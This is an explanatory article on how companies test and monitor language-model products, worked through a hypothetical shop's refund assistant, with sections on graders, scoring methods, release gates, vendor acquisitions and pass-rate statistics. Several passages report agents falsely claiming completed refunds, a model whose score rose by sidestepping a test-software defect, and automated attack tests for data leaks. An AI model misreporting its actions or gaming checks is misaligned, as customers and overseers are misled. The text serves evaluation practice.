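# Commercial tools for testing and monitoring language-model products: what they can and cannot show

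## What are these tools, and who uses them?

Testing and monitoring tools are software that companies use to find out how well their language-model products work. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Many companies build products, such as a chat assistant for a bank's customers, on another company's model. If the model can also act by calling other programs (its "tools"), the industry calls the product an agent. The company that builds the product can't predict the model's answers from its own code, so it has to try the product out and measure the results.

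Companies use these tools for pre-launch testing, which means running a product on prepared test cases before releasing a version, and for post-launch monitoring, which means recording and scoring real use after the release. Vendors call pre-launch testing "offline evaluation" and the scoring part of post-launch monitoring "online evaluation". They also often use the term "observability", which means recording enough about running software to work out later what it did.

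### One change to a refund assistant

A hypothetical online shop has an assistant that handles refund requests in a chat window. The assistant runs on a rented model. The shop's refund policy is in the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every customer message. The assistant has one tool for looking up orders and another for paying refunds. It currently asks customers who report damaged goods for a photo, and many give up at that point. The shop decides to stop asking for a photo on orders under £50, so a developer adds a sentence to the prompt.

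That sentence can change more than the developer intended. The model processes the whole prompt every time, so a line about damaged goods may also change how the assistant treats a customer whose kettle stopped working after five months. The developer types in a few messages by hand and reads the replies, which will catch a gross mistake but doesn't measure how well the assistant performs.

The test set produces the first number. A test case is one prepared input, plus whatever a scorer needs to judge the output. In one of the shop's cases, a customer writes that a £30 lamp arrived cracked, the order record shows delivery four days ago, and the right result is a £30 refund with no request for a photo. The shop's test set has 200 cases like this. A scorer turns an output into a score. It can be a few lines of code that check whether the assistant paid £30, a person who reads the reply, or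 a model grader, which is a language model prompted to score another model's output (research papers call this "LLM-as-a-judge"). People and model graders usually work from a rubric, the written criteria for a good answer. If 184 of the 200 cases pass, the pass rate is 92%.

When the developer submits the change, the shop's release pipeline (the automatic steps between an edit and the live product) runs the 200 cases again. It blocks the release if the pass rate falls below, say, 90%. OpenAI (2026) recommends roughly this arrangement in a guide for developers, with the tests stored beside the product's code. This safeguard works only if the tests run. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, points out that a test that never ran can be harder to notice than a failed one, because the pipeline may still show a pass.

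Next the shop sends a tenth of its customers to the new version and keeps the rest on the old one. If it assigns customers at random, this is an A/B test, and the shop can compare the two versions on real requests. In late 2026, Datadog, which sells general monitoring software, added a feature for comparing agent versions on live traffic, according to InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026).

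From then on, the monitoring software stores a trace of every request: the input, the model calls, the tool calls, the output, the time and the cost. One customer question can set off a dozen steps inside an agent, as Rojas (2026) notes in *A code toolkit raised $300 million this month*, and a trace keeps them in order. A trace holds only the steps the team has set the software to record, so it can look complete but lack the call that went wrong. Nobody at the shop has time to read every trace, so a model grader scores a sample, perhaps 5% of conversations. Commercial platforms also collect usage per user and feedback such as thumbs-up clicks, according to *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on measuring how companies adopt AI.

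The last measurement comes from outside the chat, from the shop's records of which refunds it paid and its phone logs of who called to complain afterwards. The shop changed the prompt so that fewer people with a cracked lamp would give up, and the 92% pass rate doesn't measure whether fewer did. If the developer finds a conversation that went badly, they can add it to the test set as case 201.

### Why ordinary monitoring misses a wrong answer

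Companies monitored their software long before language models existed, and the tools for it are mature. Whiting (2026) writes in *The 10 Coolest AI Observability And Governance Tools Of 2026 (So Far)* that makers designed these tools to warn when an application is slowing down, a server is about to fail or a network has too much traffic.

Suppose the edited assistant refunds £45 for the five-month-old kettle, against the shop's policy. The server answers in two seconds and both tool calls succeed, so no alarm goes off, because nothing those alarms measure has failed. The alarms also miss the opposite mistake, where the assistant refuses a refund to a customer who was entitled to one and the customer leaves. NAND Research's *Dynatrace Acquires Arize*, an analyst's note, describes invented facts, output quality and gradual drift in behaviour as outside the scope of conventional application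 monitoring. Jason Lopatecki, who runs the specialist vendor Arize, says teams needed to know their agents were "actually working correctly, not just running".

Testing is also difficult because the same input can give different outputs. A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text and usually draws from them at random. A conventional software test might check that a function given 2 and 3 returns 5, and one run is enough until somebody edits the code. But if the assistant wrongly pays the kettle refund one time in twenty, a test case that runs once will pass nineteen times out of twenty, and a thousand customers with old kettles will still collect about fifty refunds they shouldn't have had. Correct replies can also be worded in many ways, so a test can't rely on comparing a refusal with a stored sentence. This is much of the reason companies use model graders.

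The underlying model can also change while the shop's prompt stays the same. OpenAI's deprecation schedule lists 1 April 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-5.1 and GPT-6 Sol as its replacement. A product built on the old model has to move by then, and a newer model may not do the job better. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed teams with agents in real use and found that a newer model could break an agent whose prompts and tests had been fitted to the older one, so some teams kept the old model running alongside the new one.

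### The market

Specialist platforms, such as LangChain's LangSmith and Arize AX, sell the whole cycle as a service. According to *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition* (Whiting, 2026), Arize AX records how an agent's steps run and where delays or errors occur, and estimates how often the answers contain invented facts. Open-source libraries are free, and a team can run them on its own machines. Promptfoo is a library for pre-launch testing, and Arize AI's *Agent Observability, Evaluation & Improvement Platform* page lists a free product, Phoenix, alongside the paid one. General monitoring suites such as Datadog's and Dynatrace's, which already monitor customers' servers, have added AI features. Model makers also include testing in the platforms their customers build on.

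These categories are merging, partly through purchases. Dynatrace (2026) agreed in August to buy Arize for $915 million, about $815 million of it in cash, and Daws (2026), in *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*, reported in early October that the deal had closed. In November LangChain raised $300 million at a valuation of $3 billion, more than double its valuation a year earlier. Dina (2026), in *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG*, adds that over 7,000 organisations use LangSmith, by the company's own count. Dina (2026), in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’*, reported in September on a smaller deal, in which the software group Beacon bought Haize Labs, a startup that tests AI products by attacking them. Dynatrace also cites a projection that the market will pass $10 billion by 2030, but it does so in a press release justifying its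 purchase, so the forecast may not be cautious. The prices are decent evidence of demand, but not that the tools measure accurately.

The deal that matters most for trust in the scores is OpenAI's planned purchase of Promptfoo, announced in March 2026. OpenAI (2026) said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the parties did not disclose the terms. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the team had 23 people and that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool.

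Suppose the refund shop runs its 200 cases in Promptfoo to see whether a rival's model would serve it better than OpenAI's. OpenAI owns Promptfoo and earns money if its own model wins. This matters even if OpenAI falsifies nothing, because it decides which grader is the default, which attacks the ready-made tests include and which weaknesses get attention first. TinyFish's *OpenAI Buys Promptfoo*, a commentary from another AI vendor, argues that Promptfoo's real product was its neutrality. It adds that the default grader for Promptfoo's attack tests already ran on GPT-5, an OpenAI model, and that nobody had announced a barrier between the open-source project and OpenAI's commercial platform.

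There are replies to this objection. Webster and D'Angelo promise to keep the code open and to continue supporting many providers' models. A team also sets the models and the grading in its own configuration file, so it can check which model does the grading. And TinyFish's *Who Owns the Trust Layer* concedes that most teams skip attack testing because it is outside their normal workflow, so building it into the platform would lead to more testing. That seems right for a team that would otherwise test nothing. It helps much less when a team is choosing between model makers, and then a grader from a company with no stake in the result is worth the extra trouble. LangChain has a weaker form of the same conflict. CapitalG, which led its funding round, is the growth fund of Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google makes the Gemini models, though the fund is independent and holds only a share of LangChain.

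A model maker that owns a testing tool can also shut it down. On 3 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Evals, its own hosted testing product, on 30 November and pointed users to Promptfoo. In its guide, OpenAI tells users to rebuild their tests by hand and warns that scores based on text similarity may differ in the new system. It also advises teams to validate any rebuilt grader, especially a model grader, before relying on it. A difference between a 92% pass rate in the old tool and 89% in the new one might therefore be due entirely to the change of tool.

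### How common each practice is

The largest survey is *State of Agent Engineering* by LangChain, which sells such tools. It covers 1,340 responses to a public questionnaire that ran from 18 November to 2 December 2025.

| Practice | All respondents | Those with agents in live use |
|---|---|---|
| Some form of observability | 89% | 94% |
| Detailed tracing of steps and tool calls | 62% | 71.5% |
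| Pre-launch testing on test sets | 52.4% | not given |
| Scoring of live use | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation at all | 29.5% | 22.8% |

LangChain highlights that 89% of respondents have "some form of observability". Plain error logs might satisfy that loose phrase, so the share that keeps traces may be lower. A smaller share, 62%, can inspect an agent's individual steps. More than one in five respondents with an agent in live use don't evaluate it at all.

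LangChain sells software for these practices, and its report ends by directing readers to LangSmith. People who answer a tool vendor's questionnaire have probably thought about such tools more than most. The sample also leans heavily towards technology companies (63% of respondents) and small organisations (49% work in ones with fewer than 100 people). The figures are more likely to overstate than understate how much testing goes on.

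*Measuring Agents in Production* is a study by researchers from Berkeley and other institutions. It doesn't promote a product, although several technology companies funded it with gifts. The researchers collected 306 survey responses in 2025, kept the 86 that described systems in production or in a pilot, and interviewed 20 teams at length. Every survey question was optional, and only 31 of the 86 answered the one about evaluation. Of those 31, 74% had people check outputs, 52% used model graders and 42% used fixed rules. They could choose several answers, so the abstract's statement that 74% "depend primarily" on human evaluation is stronger than the question supports. Even if the 31 were a random sample, finding 16 that used model graders would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 35% to 68%. The sample wasn't random, because many respondents came through the researchers'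 own networks, and Pan and colleagues warn against reading their results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

Still, the two surveys give similar figures for the use of model graders. In LangChain's survey, 53.3% of organisations that evaluate use them, and 59.8% use human review. The surveys appear to differ more on pre-launch testing, since 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set, while 52.4% in LangChain's survey test before launch. Some of that gap may come from definitions, because Pan and colleagues counted only curated tasks with expected outputs, and LangChain's respondents could have had something looser in mind. The 15 teams relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring of live use, so they first measure the effect of a changed prompt on customers.

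The interviews also show why teams do without test sets. In regulated fields there is no public data to test on, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. Another team builds a different version of its product for every client, so no single test set fits. Mistakes by an agent that handles insurance may show up only later, as a financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient. Four of the five teams that built test sets used material they already had, such as logs and support tickets, which is also the obvious place for the refund shop to start.

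The shop often lacks the kind of human checking described in this study. Of the surveyed systems, 52% mainly served the company's own employees, and in many of the interviewed cases an expert approved the agent's proposal before it was carried out. Every interviewed team that used a model grader also used human reviewers. The grader sent doubtful outputs to an expert, and staff checked a random sample of the outputs it had graded confidently. When an assistant pays refunds directly to customers, no expert checks the decision first unless the shop adds that step and accepts the delay.

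## How is a product tested before launch?

Pre-launch testing follows much the same steps in every tool, from collecting test cases to allowing or blocking the release. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in its January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that testing frameworks are only as good as the cases a team runs through them.

### Collecting the cases

LangChain's *Evaluation concepts* recommends starting with 10 to 20 hand-written cases. Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 simple cases taken from real failures, because early changes to a product tend to have effects large enough to show up in a small set.

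The refund shop's staff will write the test cases they can think of. Past conversations show what customers really ask, and LangChain suggests picking the ones with bad feedback, errors or slow answers. The team can reuse the customer's input from a log, but the old assistant's reply may have been wrong, so someone still has to work out the right result. A language model can turn one good case into thirty variants in a minute, though this works best when the team gives it several good hand-written cases as templates. The variants will probably miss the same problems the templates miss.

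The test set also has to include customers who should get nothing. If the shop tests its new rule only on people who deserve a refund, an assistant that refunds everybody scores 100%. Similarly, Anthropic's test set for web search in Claude needed both questions where the model should search, such as the weather, and questions it should answer from what it knew, such as who founded Apple. The shop's test set therefore needs the five-month-old kettle, a cracked £60 vase that still requires a photo, and an order of exactly £50.

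Anthropic says a good test case is one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. A case about a £30 lamp in an £80 order doesn't meet that standard, because "orders under £50" in the shop's rule could refer to the item or the whole order. The developer has to ask whoever owns the policy which is meant, and the answer should go in both the assistant's prompt and the test. Anthropic also recommends keeping a reference solution for each case, meaning an output that passes every scorer, to prove that the case is solvable. If a strong model fails a case in all of a hundred attempts, the case is more likely to be broken than hard.

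The test should then run the same code as the live product. Braintrust's *How to build an LLM eval pipeline in GitHub Actions* (2026), a guide from a vendor of testing software, points out that a team can copy its prompt into the test file, later edit the live prompt, and keep passing tests that still use the old one. Each test case also needs a fresh copy of the order database. Otherwise one case may refund the lamp and the next may start with that refund already recorded.

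Later messages in a conversation are hard to test because a scripted customer may answer a question the assistant never asked. LangChain's *Evaluating Deep Agents* (2025) describes checking the first reply and stopping the test case early if that reply is not the expected one. Other teams use a second model to write the customer's messages.

### Scoring the output

The simplest scorer is a code check for an exact value or format. It costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time. It works well when an answer has only one right form, such as an order number or a reply that another program must read, but it is unreliable when a correct answer can take several forms. Singh's *Evaluating Deep Agents using LangSmith on AWS* includes a sample test that asks an agent how many customers are from Canada and checks whether the reply contains the character "8". This test would reject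 the correct reply "eight" and accept the wrong reply "18".

Scoring errors can lower a model's test result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a public test of whether AI can reproduce published research. One reason was that the scorer marked 96.12 wrong because the reference answer was 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after fixes to the scoring and to some unclear tasks, but the model also ran in a less restrictive set-up, so the scoring errors don't explain the whole increase.

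If the product writes code, a scorer can run that code against a set of tests. If the product acts on records, the scorer can inspect them afterwards. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the scorer checks the database for the reservation. The same kind of check is right for a refund, but it ignores what the assistant told the customer, so it would pass an assistant that pays the correct £30 but promises £50.

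Questions such as "How long do I have to return a lamp?" have a known answer that the assistant can word freely, so the scorer compares the output with a reference answer. Older methods count the words that the two texts share. This can give a wrong answer a high score, because "You can get a refund on this kettle" and "You can't get a refund on this kettle" share nearly all their words. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study of people who build products on language models, 13 participants described automated tests of whole products, including word-overlap scores and model-graded checks. The study reports that practitioners often found such tests "bordering on useless".

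Many of the same practitioners began with informal "vibe checks", trying the product by hand to see what broke. Human review is still useful later, because an expert can notice a fault that nobody wrote a check for, such as a refusal that is correct but accuses the customer of lying. But people are slow and expensive, and Anthropic adds that reviewers get tired and differ from one another. A reviewer who reads only the chat also can't tell whether the shop paid the refund.

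### Setting up a model grader

A team can ask a language model to score a single output against a rubric. This method needs no reference answer, so the team can also use it to score live conversations after launch.

A team can instead show the grader two outputs, one from the old prompt and one from the new, and ask which is better. LangChain recommends this for tasks such as summarization, where comparing two outputs is easier than scoring each on its own. The comparison doesn't show whether either output is good enough, so the grader may prefer one version even when both wrongly refund the kettle.

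In the remaining set-up, the grader compares the output with a reference answer. This is the best of these set-ups for checking facts, as long as someone keeps the reference answers up to date. If the shop drops its photo rule for small orders but the reference answer for the lamp's owner still includes a request for a photo, the grader will fail correct replies.

A short rubric for scoring one refund conversation might read:

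A team can test a refund assistant before launch by grading its conversations against the refund policy and the tool results. For each conversation, the grader answers four questions with Yes, No or Unknown and gives evidence for each answer. The first three ask whether the assistant made the decision that the policy requires for the order, whether it asked the customer only for things that the policy requires, and whether the tool results support everything it said about the refund's amount, timing and status. The conversation passes if all three answers are Yes. The fourth question, whether the last message makes clear what happens next, is reported separately. If any of the four answers is Unknown, the conversation goes to a person.

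The "Unknown" option follows Anthropic's advice to let the grader decline to answer when it lacks enough information. Anthropic also suggests grading each question in a separate call to the model. A single question such as "Was this a good reply?" would leave the grader to decide whether politeness makes up for a wrong amount.

Some rubrics use a scale. *LiveMCP-101* (2025), a benchmark for agents that use tools, has a grader rate the agent's steps from 1 to 5, with a written description of each level. A 4 allows "noticeable but non-critical omissions", while a 3 has "gaps in logic/completeness". Two careful people could easily disagree about whether a run deserves a 3 or a 4. Yes-or-no questions make such disagreements easier to find and settle.

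Test cases often combine different kinds of scorer. In Anthropic's sample refund case, a model grader checks that the agent shows empathy, gives a clear explanation and bases its answer on the policy it looked up. Code checks that the records show a resolved ticket and a processed refund. Further checks require the agent to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100, send a confirmation and finish within ten turns.

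The team must also decide how to combine the results. LangChain gives the example of a weighted score of 70% accuracy, 20% clarity and 10% conciseness. With those weights and a pass mark of 80%, a version that is accurate on only 72% of cases passes if its replies are always clear and concise. For refunds, it is safer to require a pass on both the decision and the payment, and to report style separately.

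### Scoring an agent's end state or its path

When the product is an agent, the scorer can examine the records as the agent left them (the end state) or the sequence of tool calls that produced them (the path).

τ-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer service, uses end states. As *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains, a correct sequence of tool calls defines a target state, and the agent passes if it ends in an equivalent one, whatever route it took. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, shows how to make the comparison. Its software replays the agent's calls in one fresh copy of the environment and the reference calls in another, then compares the two databases.

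Checking the database's end state works less well when the right action is to do nothing. In the kettle case, the database should remain unchanged, so both an assistant that politely explains the policy and one that crashes will pass. The case needs a second scorer to check the reply.

Some teams have no test database to inspect. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes a substitute in which one model infers from the tool calls what the database would contain, and another judges whether those contents are correct. Teams using this method don't need to build a working copy of the shop's systems, but the test result depends on how the two models interpret the run.

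Path scoring compares the agent's tool calls with a reference list. LangChain offers four modes:

| Mode | The agent passes if it made |
|---|---|
| Strict | the same calls in the same order |
| Unordered | the same calls in any order |
| Superset | all the reference calls, and possibly others |
| Subset | no calls outside the reference list |

Suppose the reference for the cracked lamp looks up the order by number, but the assistant finds the same order by the customer's email address. By default, two calls match only if their arguments match too, so this run fails in all four modes even though the customer gets the right refund. The team can loosen the comparison or list several valid routes. *AuditKIT* (2026) presents a testing library with such options, but says the scores still measure agreement with the reference and don't show that the agent completed the task.

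Anthropic generally prefers to grade what an agent produced. It considers it too rigid to require particular steps in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't expect. But a test that grades results can still reject a good one. On a flight-booking problem in τ-bench's successor, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the case as written, although Anthropic thought its solution was better for the customer. An airline might disagree, as might a shop whose assistant found loopholes in its refund policy.

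There is a good case for also scoring some of the steps an agent takes to reach the end state. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used GPT-5 to check τ-bench runs in which three models had reached the right end state. They looked for broken policy rules, invented facts, claims that didn't match the tool calls, and customer wishes or questions that the agent had ignored. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27% to 78% of the successful runs contained at least one such fault. On retail tasks, Mistral Large 3 scored 68% on end states and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 61%. When faulty runs counted as failures, Mistral's score fell to 16% and Kimi's to 27%.

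The researchers read all 131 airline runs that the grader marked as faulty and agreed with it on about 94% to 95%. This check doesn't show how many faults the grader missed. Their tally counts a small misstatement the same as a forbidden payment, so the higher figures don't mean that most successful runs were dangerous.

The reasonable compromise is to write path checks only for steps that a rule requires or forbids. The shop might require an order lookup before any payment. Langfuse's *AI agent evaluation*, a guide from the maker of an open-source testing platform, suggests forbidding the agent from calling the payment tool twice. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* describes a similar test, which fails an agent for answering a question about today's weather without searching for it.

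A team can also stop the agent after one step and check only that decision. About half of LangChain's test cases for four of its own agents did this. For the cracked lamp, the shop could check whether the assistant first looks up the order or asks for a photo. The test is quick and cheap to run, but it won't show whether the customer gets the money.

### One refund, three scorers

*OfficePrism* scores each run by its path, its end state and a model's judgement, and the three scores can differ. In the shop's case of the cracked £30 lamp, the reference path is to look up order 4471 and then call the refund tool for £30. The expected end state is one £30 refund on that order.

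The assistant looks up the order and calls the refund tool for £30. The test payment service returns a message saying that it is busy, no money has moved and the assistant should try again. Without trying again, the assistant apologises for the lamp and tells the customer that £30 is on its way to their card.

| Scorer | Evidence it used | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Path check, strict mode | Both expected calls, in order, with the right amount | Pass |
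| Model grader that receives only the chat | Right decision, no request for a photo, clear last message | Pass |
| End-state check | No refund recorded on order 4471 | Fail |

The case is a failure because the customer did not receive the refund, but it would pass if the shop took a majority vote. The path check compared the assistant's calls but ignored the payment service's reply. If the assistant had tried again and paid the refund, the extra call would have made it fail the strict path check.

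The grader might have caught the problem if it had also received the tool results, since question 3 of the rubric covers this. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives reason to doubt it. Of the study's 4,029 simulated retail conversations, 895 failed. In 47% of the failures, or about one in ten of all the conversations, the agent claimed to have completed an action when the records showed it had not.

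Advani then asked five models to tell these false successes from real ones, using several prompts. The best set-up rated the false success as more suspicious than the real one in about 64% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the full task specification didn't help. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a database query can check directly whether a success is real.

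### Testing for leaks and policy violations

Automated attack tests follow the same procedure with hostile inputs. In general, the software generates many messages designed to make the assistant reveal private information or break a rule, and a scorer checks whether any of them worked. OpenAI says Promptfoo's technology is meant to find risks including data leaks, misuse of tools and behaviour outside the company's policy.

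To test for leaks, the shop can put an invented customer in the test database and search every reply for that customer's address, though an exact-text search will miss a paraphrase. To test for policy violations, checking the end state is often enough, because a forbidden refund leaves a record. Singh describes a similar check for an agent that should only read a database. The agent fails if it runs a command that changes or deletes data. A clean result shows that the attacks the software tried failed, but it is much weaker evidence about attacks it didn't try.

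### Comparing versions and blocking a release

The tool then compares the new version with a baseline, an earlier run that the team has accepted. A sample report from Braintrust shows an average score of 83%, up three points. It also shows that eight cases improved and four got worse, which can't be seen from the average alone.

If the new prompt fixes three cases but breaks the kettle case, the pass rate rises from 92% to 93%, so the change clears the shop's 90% threshold and goes out despite the new failure. Langfuse's documentation page *Experiments in CI/CD* offers two stricter policies, which a team can combine. One blocks the release if any case on a required list fails. The other blocks it if any case that passed in the approved baseline now fails. These policies will also stop some harmless changes, since the same version can pass a case on one run and fail it on the next. That seems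 acceptable in refund cases that involve money, and the shop can use the average pass rate for the rest.

A release check also needs a rule for missing results. If 176 of the shop's 200 cases pass, the pass rate is 88%, which should block the release. But if the scorer crashes on ten of the 24 failures and the software leaves them out, the rate becomes 176 out of 190, or 93%, and the release goes ahead. Langfuse therefore tells teams to treat a missing or duplicate result as a failure of the whole check.

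Testing software blocks a low-scoring change only if the team sets it up to do so. Braintrust's software posts the scores beside the proposed change, but the team has to write the rule that turns a low score into a failure and set its code repository to require that check. The template in Braintrust's guide approves every run until the team adds a condition. Braintrust advises blocking on any confirmed safety failure, regardless of the average score, and only reporting cost and speed unless the product has a fixed limit for them. It also suggests running a small subset of the tests on each proposed change and the full set after developers merge it into the main code. This saves money, but the team would then have to hold the release until the full run finishes.

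Reading the traces is also worthwhile when a score is unexpectedly good. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Buleandra, of Anthropic, found what looked like a large improvement in a newer model. The model had begun to limit how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test software. Much of the gain disappeared once Buleandra fixed the defect.

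Sometimes the expected results have to change along with the product. In the shop's old test cases, the correct response to a cracked £30 lamp is to ask for a photo, so the new prompt should fail them. The developer has to edit those cases in the same change, and could also edit others to hide a real failure. Langfuse advises teams never to generate the approved baseline automatically from the version under test, and to put changes to the baseline through ordinary code review. A colleague can then ask why the expected answer for the kettle is now a refund.

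## What can a pass rate prove?

Suppose one version of the shop's refund assistant passes 176 of the 200 test cases, a pass rate of 88%, and every score is correct, which nobody should take for granted when a model does the grading. The shop wants to know how the assistant will do with thousands of future customers, but a different 200 cases would have given a somewhat different pass rate.

### The margin of error

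Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from Anthropic, treats test cases as a random draw from an unlimited supply of possible cases. The standard error is roughly the typical gap between the pass rate on such a draw and the pass rate on the whole supply. For a pass rate p on n cases, it is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.88 and n = 200, the standard error is 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the result is 88% plus or minus 4.5 points, or 83.5% to 92.5%. If the shop drew many new samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

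The shop's release threshold of 90% lies inside that interval. A version with a true pass rate of 88% would reach 90% on more than a fifth of random draws, and a version with a true pass rate of 92% would fall below it on about an eighth of them.

The formula works less well on small test sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of test sets with known true rates. With 100 cases, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when every case passes. If the assistant passes all 20 of the shop's cases about damaged goods, the formula gives 100% plus or minus zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software includes. For 20 passes out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For 176 out of 200, it runs from 82.8% to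 91.8%, close to the simple formula's interval. The choice therefore matters mostly when a team splits its results into small groups.

Both methods assume that the cases are a random sample of real use. The shop's staff made up some of their cases and copied others from conversations that had gone wrong, so the 4.5 points cover only random sampling error, not any error from an unrepresentative set. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that running the same cases more often won't correct that error.

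### Comparing two versions case by case

The new version passes 184 cases, a gain of 4 percentage points. If the shop treats the two pass rates as separate measurements, the margin of error on that gain is 5.9 points. That margin is too wide, because both versions were tested on the same cases, and a case that is easy for one tends to be easy for the other.

Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference on each case. A case counts as +1 if the new version fixed it, −1 if the new version broke it and 0 if the result stayed the same. Here the new version fixed 14 cases and broke 6. The average difference is still 4 points, but the margin shrinks to about 4.3, so the interval runs from −0.3 to +8.3.

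An exact paired test uses only the 20 cases that changed. If the edit had made no real difference, each change would be as likely to be a break as a fix, like a coin toss. Twenty tosses produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 about 12% of the time (p ≈ 0.12). Researchers conventionally call a difference significant only if this figure is below 5%. The shop has some evidence that the new prompt is better, but luck could easily have produced a gain of this size.

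If the new version had fixed 8 cases and broken none, the number of passes would still have risen from 176 to 184, but the evidence of an improvement would be much stronger (p = 0.008). A paired comparison requires both versions to run on the same cases, so when the shop adds case 201, it has to run the old version on it too.

Miller gives a formula for the number of cases a comparison needs. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it comes to

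n ≈ 7.85 × V / δ²

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and V is the variance of the case-by-case differences. In Miller's example, detecting 3 points takes 969 cases. In the shop's comparison a tenth of the results changed, so V is about 0.1. The shop would need nearly 900 cases to detect 3 points, and its 200 can reliably detect only about 6. With 50 cases, the upper end of Anthropic's advice for a first test set, and a fifth of the results changing, the smallest reliably detectable gain is around 16 points, so the advice holds only if early changes have effects that large.

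The shop doesn't have to wait for a significant result. If the new prompt costs nothing extra and the six broken cases are trivial, releasing it is a reasonable risk.

### Rare failures

Suppose the assistant never falsely told a customer it had paid a refund in any of the 200 cases. If its true rate of such false claims were 1.5%, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.985^200) of producing 200 clean cases in a row. The rule of three generalizes this calculation. After n cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. A perfect score on 200 cases is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%, or 1,500 false claims in 100,000 conversations. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand takes 3,000 clean cases.

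Only cases in which the failure could happen count towards n. If 20 of the 200 cases involve customers who should get no refund, only those 20 test whether the product pays a forbidden one. Twenty clean results are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14% among such customers. A small test set can't prove that a costly mistake is rare, so the shop would do better to build a limit into the payment tool, such as one that rejects any refund outside the return period.

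### Related test cases

These formulas also assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the shop wrote 20 cases by hand and had a language model turn each into ten variants. It now has 200 cases, but an assistant that misreads one message about a cracked lamp will probably misread most variants of that message.

Miller's solution is the clustered standard error, which adds a term to the ordinary variance for every pair of cases from the same family. These terms raise the total when related cases tend to pass or fail together. If all the variants in each family give the same result, each family counts as a single observation. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, three times the ordinary figure of 0.44.

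If the correlation between the shop's variants is 0.5, its margin of error grows from 4.5 points to about 10.6, as if it had only 36 unrelated cases. Even that margin may be too small. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors still gave intervals that were too narrow on small test sets, and only a Bayesian model that included the families of variants reached the right coverage. The shop can't use either method unless it records which original each variant came from.

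### Running each case more than once

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much a score varies when nothing about the product changes. They tested twelve combinations of model, agent software and temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are), running each ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

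Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers group requests still change the output slightly. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning matched for the first 93 tokens (pieces of words), then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". They then searched different places, and only one solved the task. Lowering the temperature just for the tests also means testing a different product. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

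The shop can run the old version twice to measure how much the results vary when the prompt stays the same. If 15 of the 200 results differ between those two runs, the new prompt may not have caused most of the 20 changes in the comparison above.

Averaging several runs of each case reduces this noise, but only up to a point. With K runs of each of n cases,

variance of the pass rate = (B + W/K) / n

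where W is the average run-to-run variance within a case and B is the variance between the cases' true pass rates. More runs shrink W/K and leave B as it was. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, present models that separate such sources of variance and also estimate how hard each test item is. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, going from one run of each question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

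Counting every run as a new case is a serious mistake. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 results as 400 independent tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure was 7.3. For the same reason, running the shop's 200 cases fifteen times doesn't provide the 3,000 clean cases that the rule of three requires.

Extra runs are much more useful for telling which version is better on a particular list of cases. With the typical noise they observed, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point gain on their 500 tasks takes about nine runs per version, and a 1-point gain takes 36. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training on 98 retail tasks, with 20 runs of each. Its average success rate rose by 3.9 points, with a standard error of 0.8. That error appears to cover only run-to-run variation, so the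 gain is well established for those 98 tasks but less certain for other retail requests. The trained model did better on 45 tasks but worse on 16, which the average doesn't show.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

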